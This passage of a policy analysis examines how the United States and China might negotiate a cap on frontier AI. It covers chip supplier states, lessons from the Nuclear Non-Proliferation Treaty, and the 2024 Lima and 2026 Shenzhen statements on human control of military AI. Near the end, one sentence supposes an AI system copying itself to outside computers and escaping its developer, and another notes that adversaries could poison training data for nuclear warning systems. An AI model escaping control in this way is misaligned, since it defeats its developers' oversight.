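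O'Keefe warns that if China did succeed, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China joined. States that the allies refused to supply could buy from Chinese companies instead. A deal between the two powers would already include China, so Beijing could stop those sales. Chinese self-sufficiency would therefore make China more necessary to any coalition that wanted to control supply, without making the other suppliers less so, because a state refused by Huawei could still go to TSMC or Samsung.

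It would, however, end a form of pressure on China itself. As long as Chinese factories need foreign parts and service engineers, the suppliers can withdraw them if Beijing breaks a deal. ASML's finance chief argues that further restrictions would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the domestic equipment rule suggests that Beijing is preparing for a cut-off.

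China still imports nearly all its lithography machines despite its money, engineers and determination. Smaller states such as France or South Korea are therefore very unlikely to replace ASML during a deal that lasts a few years, and the Dutch chokepoint looks secure for that long.

### Member, bound supplier or silent partner

A supplier state could take part in a deal in three ways. As a full member, it would sign the agreement and have a say in its rules. As a bound supplier, it would not sign the agreement, but its companies would follow American rules because they needed American technology. In silent cooperation, its government would adjust its export licences to fit the deal without joining it, and perhaps without even acknowledging the connection, much as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023.

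| Form | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | Export controls, factory inspections and limits on the state's own developers | Slow to negotiate, and the state can hold out for better terms |
| Bound supplier | Export controls and company reports | No right to inspect; allies resent it and companies may design out American parts |
| Silent cooperation | Export controls enforced by the state's own officials | A new government can end it, and China cannot easily verify it |

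The MIRI draft attracts China partly by giving it an equal place on a council of two. If the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea joined with equal votes, the United States and its allies would outnumber China five to one, a problem the allied plans don't face. China would probably insist on keeping its veto or on adding members friendly to it. The suppliers might therefore have to settle for a right to be consulted, or a vote only on matters that affect their factories.

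The Netherlands, Germany and Japan could do most of what a cap requires by quietly refusing certain sales through their existing licensing systems. Japan would have a stronger claim to a vote if projects like Noetra brought its developers close to the cap. Taiwan's realistic choice is to be a bound supplier, with a separate inspection agreement that avoids the question of its status.

Of the suppliers, South Korea has the strongest claim to full membership. A cap lasting several years would require it both to refuse chips to others and to restrain its own AI companies, and American export rules are badly suited to restraining those companies. For a six-month halt, the United States and China could probably leave out all the suppliers, because nobody could buy and install enough new chips in that time to matter.

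## How two powers could bring in or restrain other states

A cap that lasted several years would work only if South Korea, and probably France and Japan, restrained their own AI companies. Washington and Beijing might be able to secure this without giving those governments any say in the deal. The two powers could then found the arrangement alone, though it would still need other members. Scher and colleagues think a coalition that included both powers could attract nearly all other states to their draft treaty, some of them reluctantly. This depends on what the two powers can offer or threaten, and on whether they would do so together.

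### Levers on outsiders

The mildest way to influence other states is to control their access to chips and models. Under the draft treaty, members could make and own AI chips without fear of other states intervening, which Scher and colleagues count as a reason to join. Non-members could still rent supervised chips in members' data centres over the internet. If that proved too generous, members could end the rentals and also block non-members from using their AI models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, combines export controls against states that stay out with technical support for those that join. But Aguirre's founding group is the United States, China and every other country with advanced chipmaking, so he assumes the suppliers have already joined.

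The American order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can cut off access to a model. A month later, experts at a private forum on AI cooperation observed that many of America's partners wanted reassurance about their future access, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Some companies were turning to Chinese models. The United States and China could remove that alternative by acting together, but only for future models. A company in Seoul, for example, could keep using the open-weight models it had already downloaded.

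Security guarantees can reduce a government's fear of what a hostile neighbour will do with frontier AI, which may be its reason for wanting the technology. The United States already protects Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, which include most of the leading candidates to become a third developer. China has far fewer allies to reassure. A guarantee is less likely to restrain a government that wants AI for economic growth, or one that dislikes depending on America, as France did when it built its own nuclear weapons despite American protection.

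The sanctions Scher and colleagues list are trade restrictions, asset limits, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China have the two largest economies, so they could do great damage to a small country by cutting it off together. They would find it harder to punish South Korea, because American AI companies need its memory chips. An appeal to the Security Council would not help against a French developer, because France has a veto.

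The last option is force. The draft treaty would allow a member to sabotage a superintelligence project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. These include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. A threat to bomb a data centre outside Paris would be much less credible. Threats of force are therefore most credible against states that are unlikely to reach the frontier anyway.

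### The treaty that two rivals drafted

The main precedent for two rivals recruiting the rest of the world is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft in 1965 and took almost two years to agree on a text. On 24 August 1967 they submitted matching drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they co-chaired. Five countries had nuclear weapons by then. President Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, argued that the issue was now whether nations would agree to stop matters getting worse, rather than whether some had the weapons while others did not.

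Other members of the committee, known as the ENDC, looked for gaps. According to its minutes, the delegate of the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) complained that the first article forbade nuclear states to help others get the bomb but did not forbid non-nuclear states to do so, even though more and more of them could potentially acquire one. An AI deal that bound only the United States and China would have a similar gap, because a French or South Korean company could still help a developer elsewhere. The two chairs revised their text in January 1968 and again soon afterwards. On 1 July, just over ten months after the matching drafts, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty.

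In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only five more countries have built them since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) gives these figures but notes that how much credit the treaty deserves is debatable.

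### Each superpower restrains its own clients

There are two common explanations for why so many states accepted the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. One is that it was a grand bargain in which countries without the bomb gave up the right to build it in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The other is that the superpowers acted as a cartel and imposed the treaty on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most governments comply willingly because they would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world full of them, and the superpowers coerce the few that still want the bomb. Coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without it.

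The superpowers also had to coordinate their pressure on other states. If the United States had made an ally abandon a weapons programme while the Soviet Union quietly helped one of its own allies build a bomb, Washington would have angered a friend and weakened its own side for nothing. Each superpower therefore restrained its clients on the understanding that the other would do the same, and neither helped a state that the other was trying to stop. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at the expense of other states. In their view, the superpowers could have promoted a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Both changed their minds because of trouble with newly nuclear allies, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China.

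The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of this account in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). He thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and that the two superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other. He also doubts that they were consistent. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in May 1974, when West Germany was already committed to the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

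Washington made exceptions too. Bell et al. (2023) credit it with persuading or coercing West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes, but with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan it settled for deals that kept their arsenals hidden. Nuti concludes that both superpowers put non-proliferation aside when something more urgent arose. His evidence suggests that collusion is unreliable when a valued ally breaks the rules, though it doesn't refute the idea of collusion.

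### The price of a signature

Some states needed more persuading than others. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models this as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to pairs of rival states. Let z be the value of the influence that a state gains if it has nuclear weapons and its rival does not, which is also what it loses if only the rival has them. Let c be the cost of building the weapons. A state then gains z − c by arming, whatever its rival does. The nuclear powers offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out. A state joins if

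a + d ≥ z − c.

If the weapons are worth 50 to a state and cost 20, for example, the reward for joining and the penalty for staying out must together be worth at least 30. A state that joins might still cheat. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, and those caught lose the reward and are punished, the reward and the punishment must together be worth at least 60 to keep the state honest.

Verdier argues that the most efficient approach is a standard treaty for states that give up little, supplemented by separate deals for those that give up more. Offering every state enough to satisfy the most reluctant one would be wasteful. Mexico, Senegal and several others quickly joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on its standard terms. South Korea, which planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb, needed a separate deal. The United States stopped the purchase by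 threatening to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor South Korea was building, and by promising to keep American troops in the country.

Some states rejected any deal the nuclear powers could reasonably offer, so the powers left those states out and in some cases punished them. Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, Cuba and Algeria took decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea are still outside it.

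In 1975, the year after India's nuclear test, the United States and the Soviet Union formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group with Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada to control exports of nuclear fuel and technology. The two superpowers still had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel, and kept it until 1977. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel, and that great-power rivalry makes such cartels harder to sustain. This history supports starting with two countries, but it also suggests that they will need the other suppliers, since the most successful example had brought in five more within seven years.

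### Where the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows which policies would fail. The closest match is between AI chips and the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Both are essential physical inputs, and governments can limit who gets them. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Published model weights have no nuclear equivalent.

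Coe and Vaynman's central condition is that only a few states need coercing, and this may well hold for AI. Few other countries might train a frontier model, and many of them, such as South Korea and Japan, depend on the United States for protection. Washington has used such leverage before, when it stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

South Korea in the 1970s, however, was giving up only a weapon. AI also provides income, scientific discoveries and better public services, so a troop commitment would replace less of what a country lost by giving it up. In Verdier's terms, z includes these benefits as well as influence over rivals, so it might be large even for a country with no enemies. More states would then need separate deals.

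The cost of going ahead also falls as algorithms improve. If c fell by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the cost to the state in the example above would drop from 20 to about 7 in the first year, and the state's gain from going ahead would rise from 30 to about 43. The two powers would have to keep improving their offer or increasing their threats, unless they could stop research into better algorithms everywhere.

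The nuclear powers could also leave out the hardest cases without defeating their purpose. The two AI powers could do the same if they only wanted to make cyberattacks less common, but a halt to superintelligence allows no exceptions. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging for modest AI deals but discouraging for a halt.

The other big difference is how worried governments are. Several works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both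 wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think the major powers are unlikely to reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like. If so, the means Washington and Beijing have of influencing other states matter less than whether the two come to share a fear about AI.

### Two blocs instead of one

In 2026 the two governments were recruiting partners against each other. The American group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after a June summit in Washington, according to Tanner and colleagues. The ten that joined around that time included Germany and the European Union. The founding declaration is not binding, but the United States hopes it will lead to joint projects and coordinated export controls.

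The Netherlands also joined in June. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration the same week his government was lobbying Washington against a bill that could stop ASML from selling some machines to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch evidently did not agree to follow American export policy when they joined. Taiwan attended the summit as a non-signatory, 何 reported, and endorsed the group's principles in a separate joint statement. An AI deal that needed Taiwan's cooperation but could not have its signature might also use a separate joint statement.

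China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping launched in Shanghai in July. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues describe a forum whose participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organization was more for show than a source of clear commitments. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI, but the participants suggested that China has so far done this more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

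American officials then drafted a letter telling countries to choose. It was addressed to the 35 signatories of the June summit's statement on AI opportunity, a looser group that includes the members of Pax Silica. The officials wrote that membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", evidently meaning China's. Reuters, in an August report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would hold back AI everywhere.

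Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It is the only country to have joined both groups, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, and it has large reserves of minerals that the United States wants to stop buying from China. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* treats Kazakhstan's decision as a test of whether the American threat has any force. The decision tests little else, because Kazakhstan is not close to training a frontier model.

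### Clients to deliver, or rivals to outbid

On an optimistic reading, the two blocs are what Coe and Vaynman's model requires. The Cold War superpowers could restrain other states partly because those states already belonged to one of their camps. Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, so Washington already has a forum with most of the suppliers and several of the possible developers. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, each could take the terms to its own partners.

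The work would be very unevenly divided, however. The other countries most likely to develop frontier AI are mostly American partners, so Washington would have to do most of the persuading and put up with most of the resentment. China's main contribution would be to restrain its own companies, especially those that publish their models' weights. American officials might suspect that they were weakening their allies while China gave up little abroad. Chinese officials could answer that halting their own industry was a bigger sacrifice than any that Kazakhstan or another partner could make.

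Competition for members may, however, make joint enforcement less likely. A country that loses access to one bloc's chips or models can turn to the other, which reduces the penalty for staying out of any deal. A country with something to sell, such as Kazakhstan, can ask both sides for a better offer. Gheorghe's finding about supplier cartels supports this concern, as does the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, which warned in January 2026 that great-power competition was eroding even the cooperation that supports nuclear non-proliferation.

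A cap is also hard to reconcile with the American bloc's purpose. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, told the June summit that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Partners joined to get investment and technology, and a cap would be almost the opposite of what Washington had promised them.

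The evidence from 2026 better supports the less hopeful reading, because neither government has used its bloc to restrain anyone's AI development. But the Cold War alliances were also built for rivalry, and the superpowers later used them to enforce a treaty they both wanted. The blocs could become useful in the same way after Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, though they do not make that agreement easier to reach.

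### Objections to a "G2"

"G2" is a nickname for the idea that the United States and China should settle global questions between themselves. Other governments object to handling AI this way mainly because they would have to live under rules they had not helped to write and would depend even more on two powers they do not fully trust.

The first objection is about legitimacy. Hatz notes that plans run by a club of advanced states risk creating or deepening a global hierarchy, a criticism also made of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but according to Verdier the United States and the Soviet Union never kept that promise, and the failure has caused disputes at every review conference. A government that accepted a cap on AI in exchange for a promised share of the benefits might expect that promise to be broken too.

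Many governments also want something other than a cap. In July 2026, all 193 members of the United Nations took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that in the preparatory consultations, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If the two powers offered only safety, they would be asking these governments to postpone their own priority, perhaps for decades.

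The second objection, about dependence, has been especially strong in France. French critics have described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. Tao's newspaper, *Global Times*, is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, but it attributes the remark to a Euronews report. Some software developers responded to the American draft letter by arguing that countries should build their own systems and rely on neither bloc. The Next Web remarked that paying for such systems is harder than calling for them.

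A deal between the two powers would make other states harder to restrain. At present, a company that loses access to an American model can use a Chinese one. If Washington and Beijing coordinated their restrictions, the company would lose that alternative. France, Japan and South Korea would then have more reason to develop their own chips and models, which the two powers would be trying to prevent.

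Middle powers can also deal directly with the leading developers. Tanner and colleagues report that when France hosted the G7 summit in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to discuss regulation and AI infrastructure with the leaders over lunch. France also included South Korea, India and three other partner countries in the summit's discussions. But the United States belongs to the G7, so France was not acting without it. China is not a member, although its companies publish the best open-weight models.

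Supporters of starting with two powers can reply that the alternatives are slower and less likely to limit anything. No agreement can cap frontier AI if the United States or China rejects it, so a large conference might spend years on a draft that one of them then refuses. Scher and colleagues keep the Executive Council in their draft agreement small for a similar reason. The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the argument about speed. The United States and the Soviet Union needed almost two years to agree with each other, then less than one to bring more than 50 other countries to a signing ceremony.

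This is a good argument for letting the two powers draft the agreement, but not for letting them decide the final text alone. Before anyone signed the 1968 treaty, the other members of the Geneva committee could propose changes, and the superpowers accepted some. South Korea, France and Japan would have more bargaining power over an AI cap than most of those countries had in 1968, because any of the three might be able to break the cap. They could reasonably ask for a vote on when it ends.

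## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons decisions

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence agreement covers less than people often assume. They reached it without South Korea, France, Japan or any other country whose help a cap on frontier AI would probably need.

### How the two leaders came to agree

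Biden and Xi had agreed to work together on AI risk a year earlier, at a summit in Woodside, California. Their officials then held talks on AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. Agreement on nuclear weapons decisions took longer. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Biden's national security adviser told reporters in Lima, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

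Months before the statement, in July 2024, China broke off talks with the United States about reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). A reporter at Sullivan's briefing said China had also recently refused to sign a document opposing the use of AI in nuclear launches, which came out of a meeting in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that only Beijing could explain its decision.

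China likely agreed in part because the statement required little of it. China could promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without counting or revealing its missiles. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which concerns practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. China has long resisted formal arms control talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

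Biden had about two months left in office. When asked whether Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything.

### Two readouts and one shared sentence

Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, rather than a joint text signed by both leaders. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety, and "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

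The main Chinese version is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its sentence on nuclear weapons matches the American one, except that the presidents "stressed" rather than affirmed the need for human control. It omits the other two points. About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson included both in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which closely matches the American readout. The two governments therefore agreed on what their leaders had said, although China at first left out the military use of AI.

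The nuclear sentence in these English versions does not mention AI, so readers have to infer from the surrounding sentences that AI is the alternative to human control. The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, two journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection closer by putting human control in the same sentence as AI governance. A short English item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes it explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

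### What human control leaves open

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, though headlines such as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* can give that impression. These systems do much more than pass on a launch order. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, includes situational awareness, planning and the management of forces among their functions.

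| Function | What AI might do | Does the Lima sentence restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sort sensor data and report incoming missiles | No |
| Planning and targeting | Select targets and match weapons to them | No |
| Decision support | Summarise the situation and recommend a response | No, provided a human decides |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Order a launch | Yes |
| Communications | Route the order to submarines or missile crews | No |
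| Delivery | Steer a weapon after a human has ordered its launch | No |

Suppose an AI warning system reports 40 approaching missiles, and a second system recommends a response. The president has ten minutes and approves the recommendation. Because a human made the decision, the government has kept the promise it made in Lima, even if the warning resulted from a software error.

RSIS explains why such errors are hard to rule out. Developers have very little data for training or testing these systems, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. Officers under pressure may also rely too much on a machine because its advice seems more objective than a colleague's.

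A complete ban would not necessarily be safer, because an AI system that compared several sensors might recognise a false alarm that a tired officer had missed. But the Lima statement left AI in the process, where it could still have considerable influence on what a president believes in those ten minutes.

The two governments also left "human control" undefined. A leader might order in advance that a machine fire if it detected a nuclear explosion in the capital. It is unclear from the sentence whether this counts as human control, since a human would have chosen the policy but a machine would decide when to apply it. Biden and Xi announced no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the promise. Checking would be extremely difficult because inspectors would have to examine software inside some of each country's most secret systems.

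### A promise that costs little

Sullivan admitted that he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media noted that the Biden administration had already prohibited this in a national security memo the month before. Leaders generally want to keep this decision for themselves, so each side gained from the other's promise without giving up anything it wanted.

Invented figures illustrate the difference between this promise and a cap on frontier AI. Suppose a country that lets a machine order launches gains 1 from a faster response, but the risk of an accident harms it and its rival by 5 each. Whatever the rival does, the country is better off by 4 if it keeps humans in charge. Both will do so even without an agreement, and neither needs to inspect the other, because a country that cheated would be worse off.

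Suppose a country loses 10 by pausing frontier training and gains 15 if its rival pauses. If both pause, each gains 5. But each country is 10 better off if it keeps training, whatever its rival does, so a pause would need some way to detect and punish cheating.

The Lima promise still has some value, mainly as reassurance. If Chinese officers believed that an American machine could launch missiles by itself, they might expect less warning in a crisis and keep their own forces on higher alert. Sullivan saw a long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field, and he regarded the statement as a basic principle to build on.

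The gain from automation may not always be so small. A government that feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond might want a machine to retaliate for them. If that benefit outweighed the risk of an accident, keeping the promise would mean giving up an advantage, and the lack of any inspection would matter a great deal.

The deal needed both the United States and China, but no other country, because it had the narrow purpose of preventing a machine on either side from starting a nuclear war between them. No third country can hand an American or Chinese launch decision to a machine.

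### The seven other nuclear-armed states

Keeping machines from launching any nuclear weapon would require the participation of all nine nuclear-armed countries, because any country left out could still let a machine launch one. The Lima statement covers only one of the 36 possible pairs of these countries. It does not cover the United States and Russia as a pair, though they have the two largest arsenals, or India and Pakistan.

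In December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle to all states with a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* credits to Mexico. The Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make similar ones. It also demanded human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any AI in it, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to tell international forums about them voluntarily, within the limits of national security.

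The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Its declaration on human control, as cited in the resolution | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | Against |
| China | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
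| Britain and France | Covers all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| Russia, Israel and North Korea | None cited | Against |
| India and Pakistan | None cited | Abstained |

These votes do not mean that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though their own policy is stronger than the one Biden and Xi agreed on. Their policy also covers actions that inform a decision, which presumably include early warning. RSIS reports that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in command systems, and that China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems and to recognise that countries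 manage and disclose their systems differently.

RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent the resolution from creating an expectation about how they should behave, even though it has no legal force. The United States was fairly open about this when it voted on a broader resolution about military AI. It had supported a similar text in 2024 but now warned against "creating a global governance regime", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The broader resolution was supported by 167 countries and opposed by five, including the United States and Russia. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

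Non-nuclear states have continued to press the issue. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend the conference. A large majority of countries can repeat the principle every year without winning over any of the seven states that could break it.

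### From Lima to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi took up a broader version of the idea two years later, when they met on 19 November 2026 during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not act autonomously "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has his full remarks.

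SI stands for "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". Bessent therefore did not mean only machines smarter than humans.

Bessent's two phrases describe different promises. If humans had to take part in every military decision that involves AI, armed forces might have to give up defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. A promise about major actions would restrict them much less, because political leaders normally approve major operations already. Later in the interview Bessent used the weaker version, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not say how large an operation has to be to count as major, or whether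 a human who approved a plan with a single click would count as involved.

The Chinese account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not indicate that Trump agreed to this, and it does not mention military AI. Neither the readout nor the Reuters report refers to a joint text. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work nine days after the meeting.

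China's silence is a reason for caution, but it does not prove Bessent wrong. According to Davenport, after the leaders' May meeting in Beijing, the White House had claimed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published almost the same sentence within a day. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

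Bessent's claim that competition over AI would not affect the understanding fits the Lima case well. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. The two governments can evidently agree that a human should approve a major attack while they continue to compete over AI.

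They are less willing to accept binding rules on the subject. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons that week, and that the outcome left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

### The three-power declaration

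Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a joint declaration. They could have extended the Lima sentence to the three largest nuclear arsenals by repeating it. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points, none of which mentions AI. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and limits on international courts such as the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

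The declaration contains no arms-control commitments and sets no date for the dialogue. Putin conceded its goals were not ambitious and said nobody would have to comply with it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The dialogue could still cover AI in command systems. That would suit Russia's stated preference for discussing the subject among nuclear powers first, although Britain, France and the four other nuclear-armed states would be absent.

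### Limits on frontier AI

The Lima statement offers some encouragement to supporters of a two-party deal. Two rivals that had stopped talking about nuclear risk agreed on a principle without a treaty or much trust. The principle also lasted beyond Biden's presidency. Trump's administration had promised Sullivan nothing, but two years later it counted a broader version among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. This modestly supports Sullivan's hope that others would build on the statement, although nobody has yet added a definition or a way to check compliance.

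The statement is weak evidence that the United States and China could cap frontier AI, because neither is known to have stopped doing anything as a result. The UN vote is probably a better guide to how they would react to a stricter limit. In Lima they accepted human control over a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the General Assembly called for human control over the whole nuclear command system, and neither country voted in favour. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States had a new president and the two governments have less control over a UN resolution than over a statement by their own leaders. But China had the same leader, and it shared the Western powers' objection that the text neglected AI's possible benefits to these systems. Both governments seem much more willing to rule out uses of AI they do not want than to limit uses they might want.

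The Lima statement is a reasonable model for promises about frontier AI that each government would want to keep anyway. For example, the two governments might agree that no AI system should copy itself to outside computers without a human's permission, since neither gains from a model that escapes its developer. Such a promise could be useful if it led the two sides to compare precautions. It would not slow the training of more capable models.

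Unlike the Lima statement, a cap would also have to withstand the actions of outsiders. If Russia let a machine control its nuclear missiles, the whole world would be in more danger, but China would still have good reason to keep humans in charge of its own. If a French or South Korean developer trained a model beyond the cap, however, the United States and China would each have a new reason to abandon the cap.

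## How a two-party AI deal would be kept or broken

A cap on frontier AI would require each government to limit its own development, relying on the other's promise to do the same. Officials would have to talk, agree on a commitment, find ways to verify it and decide how a party could withdraw. By early December 2026, the United States and China had only held talks and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

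### Talks on frontier AI, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials led the American delegation, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round in that form.

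AI then became a small item in meetings about trade. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

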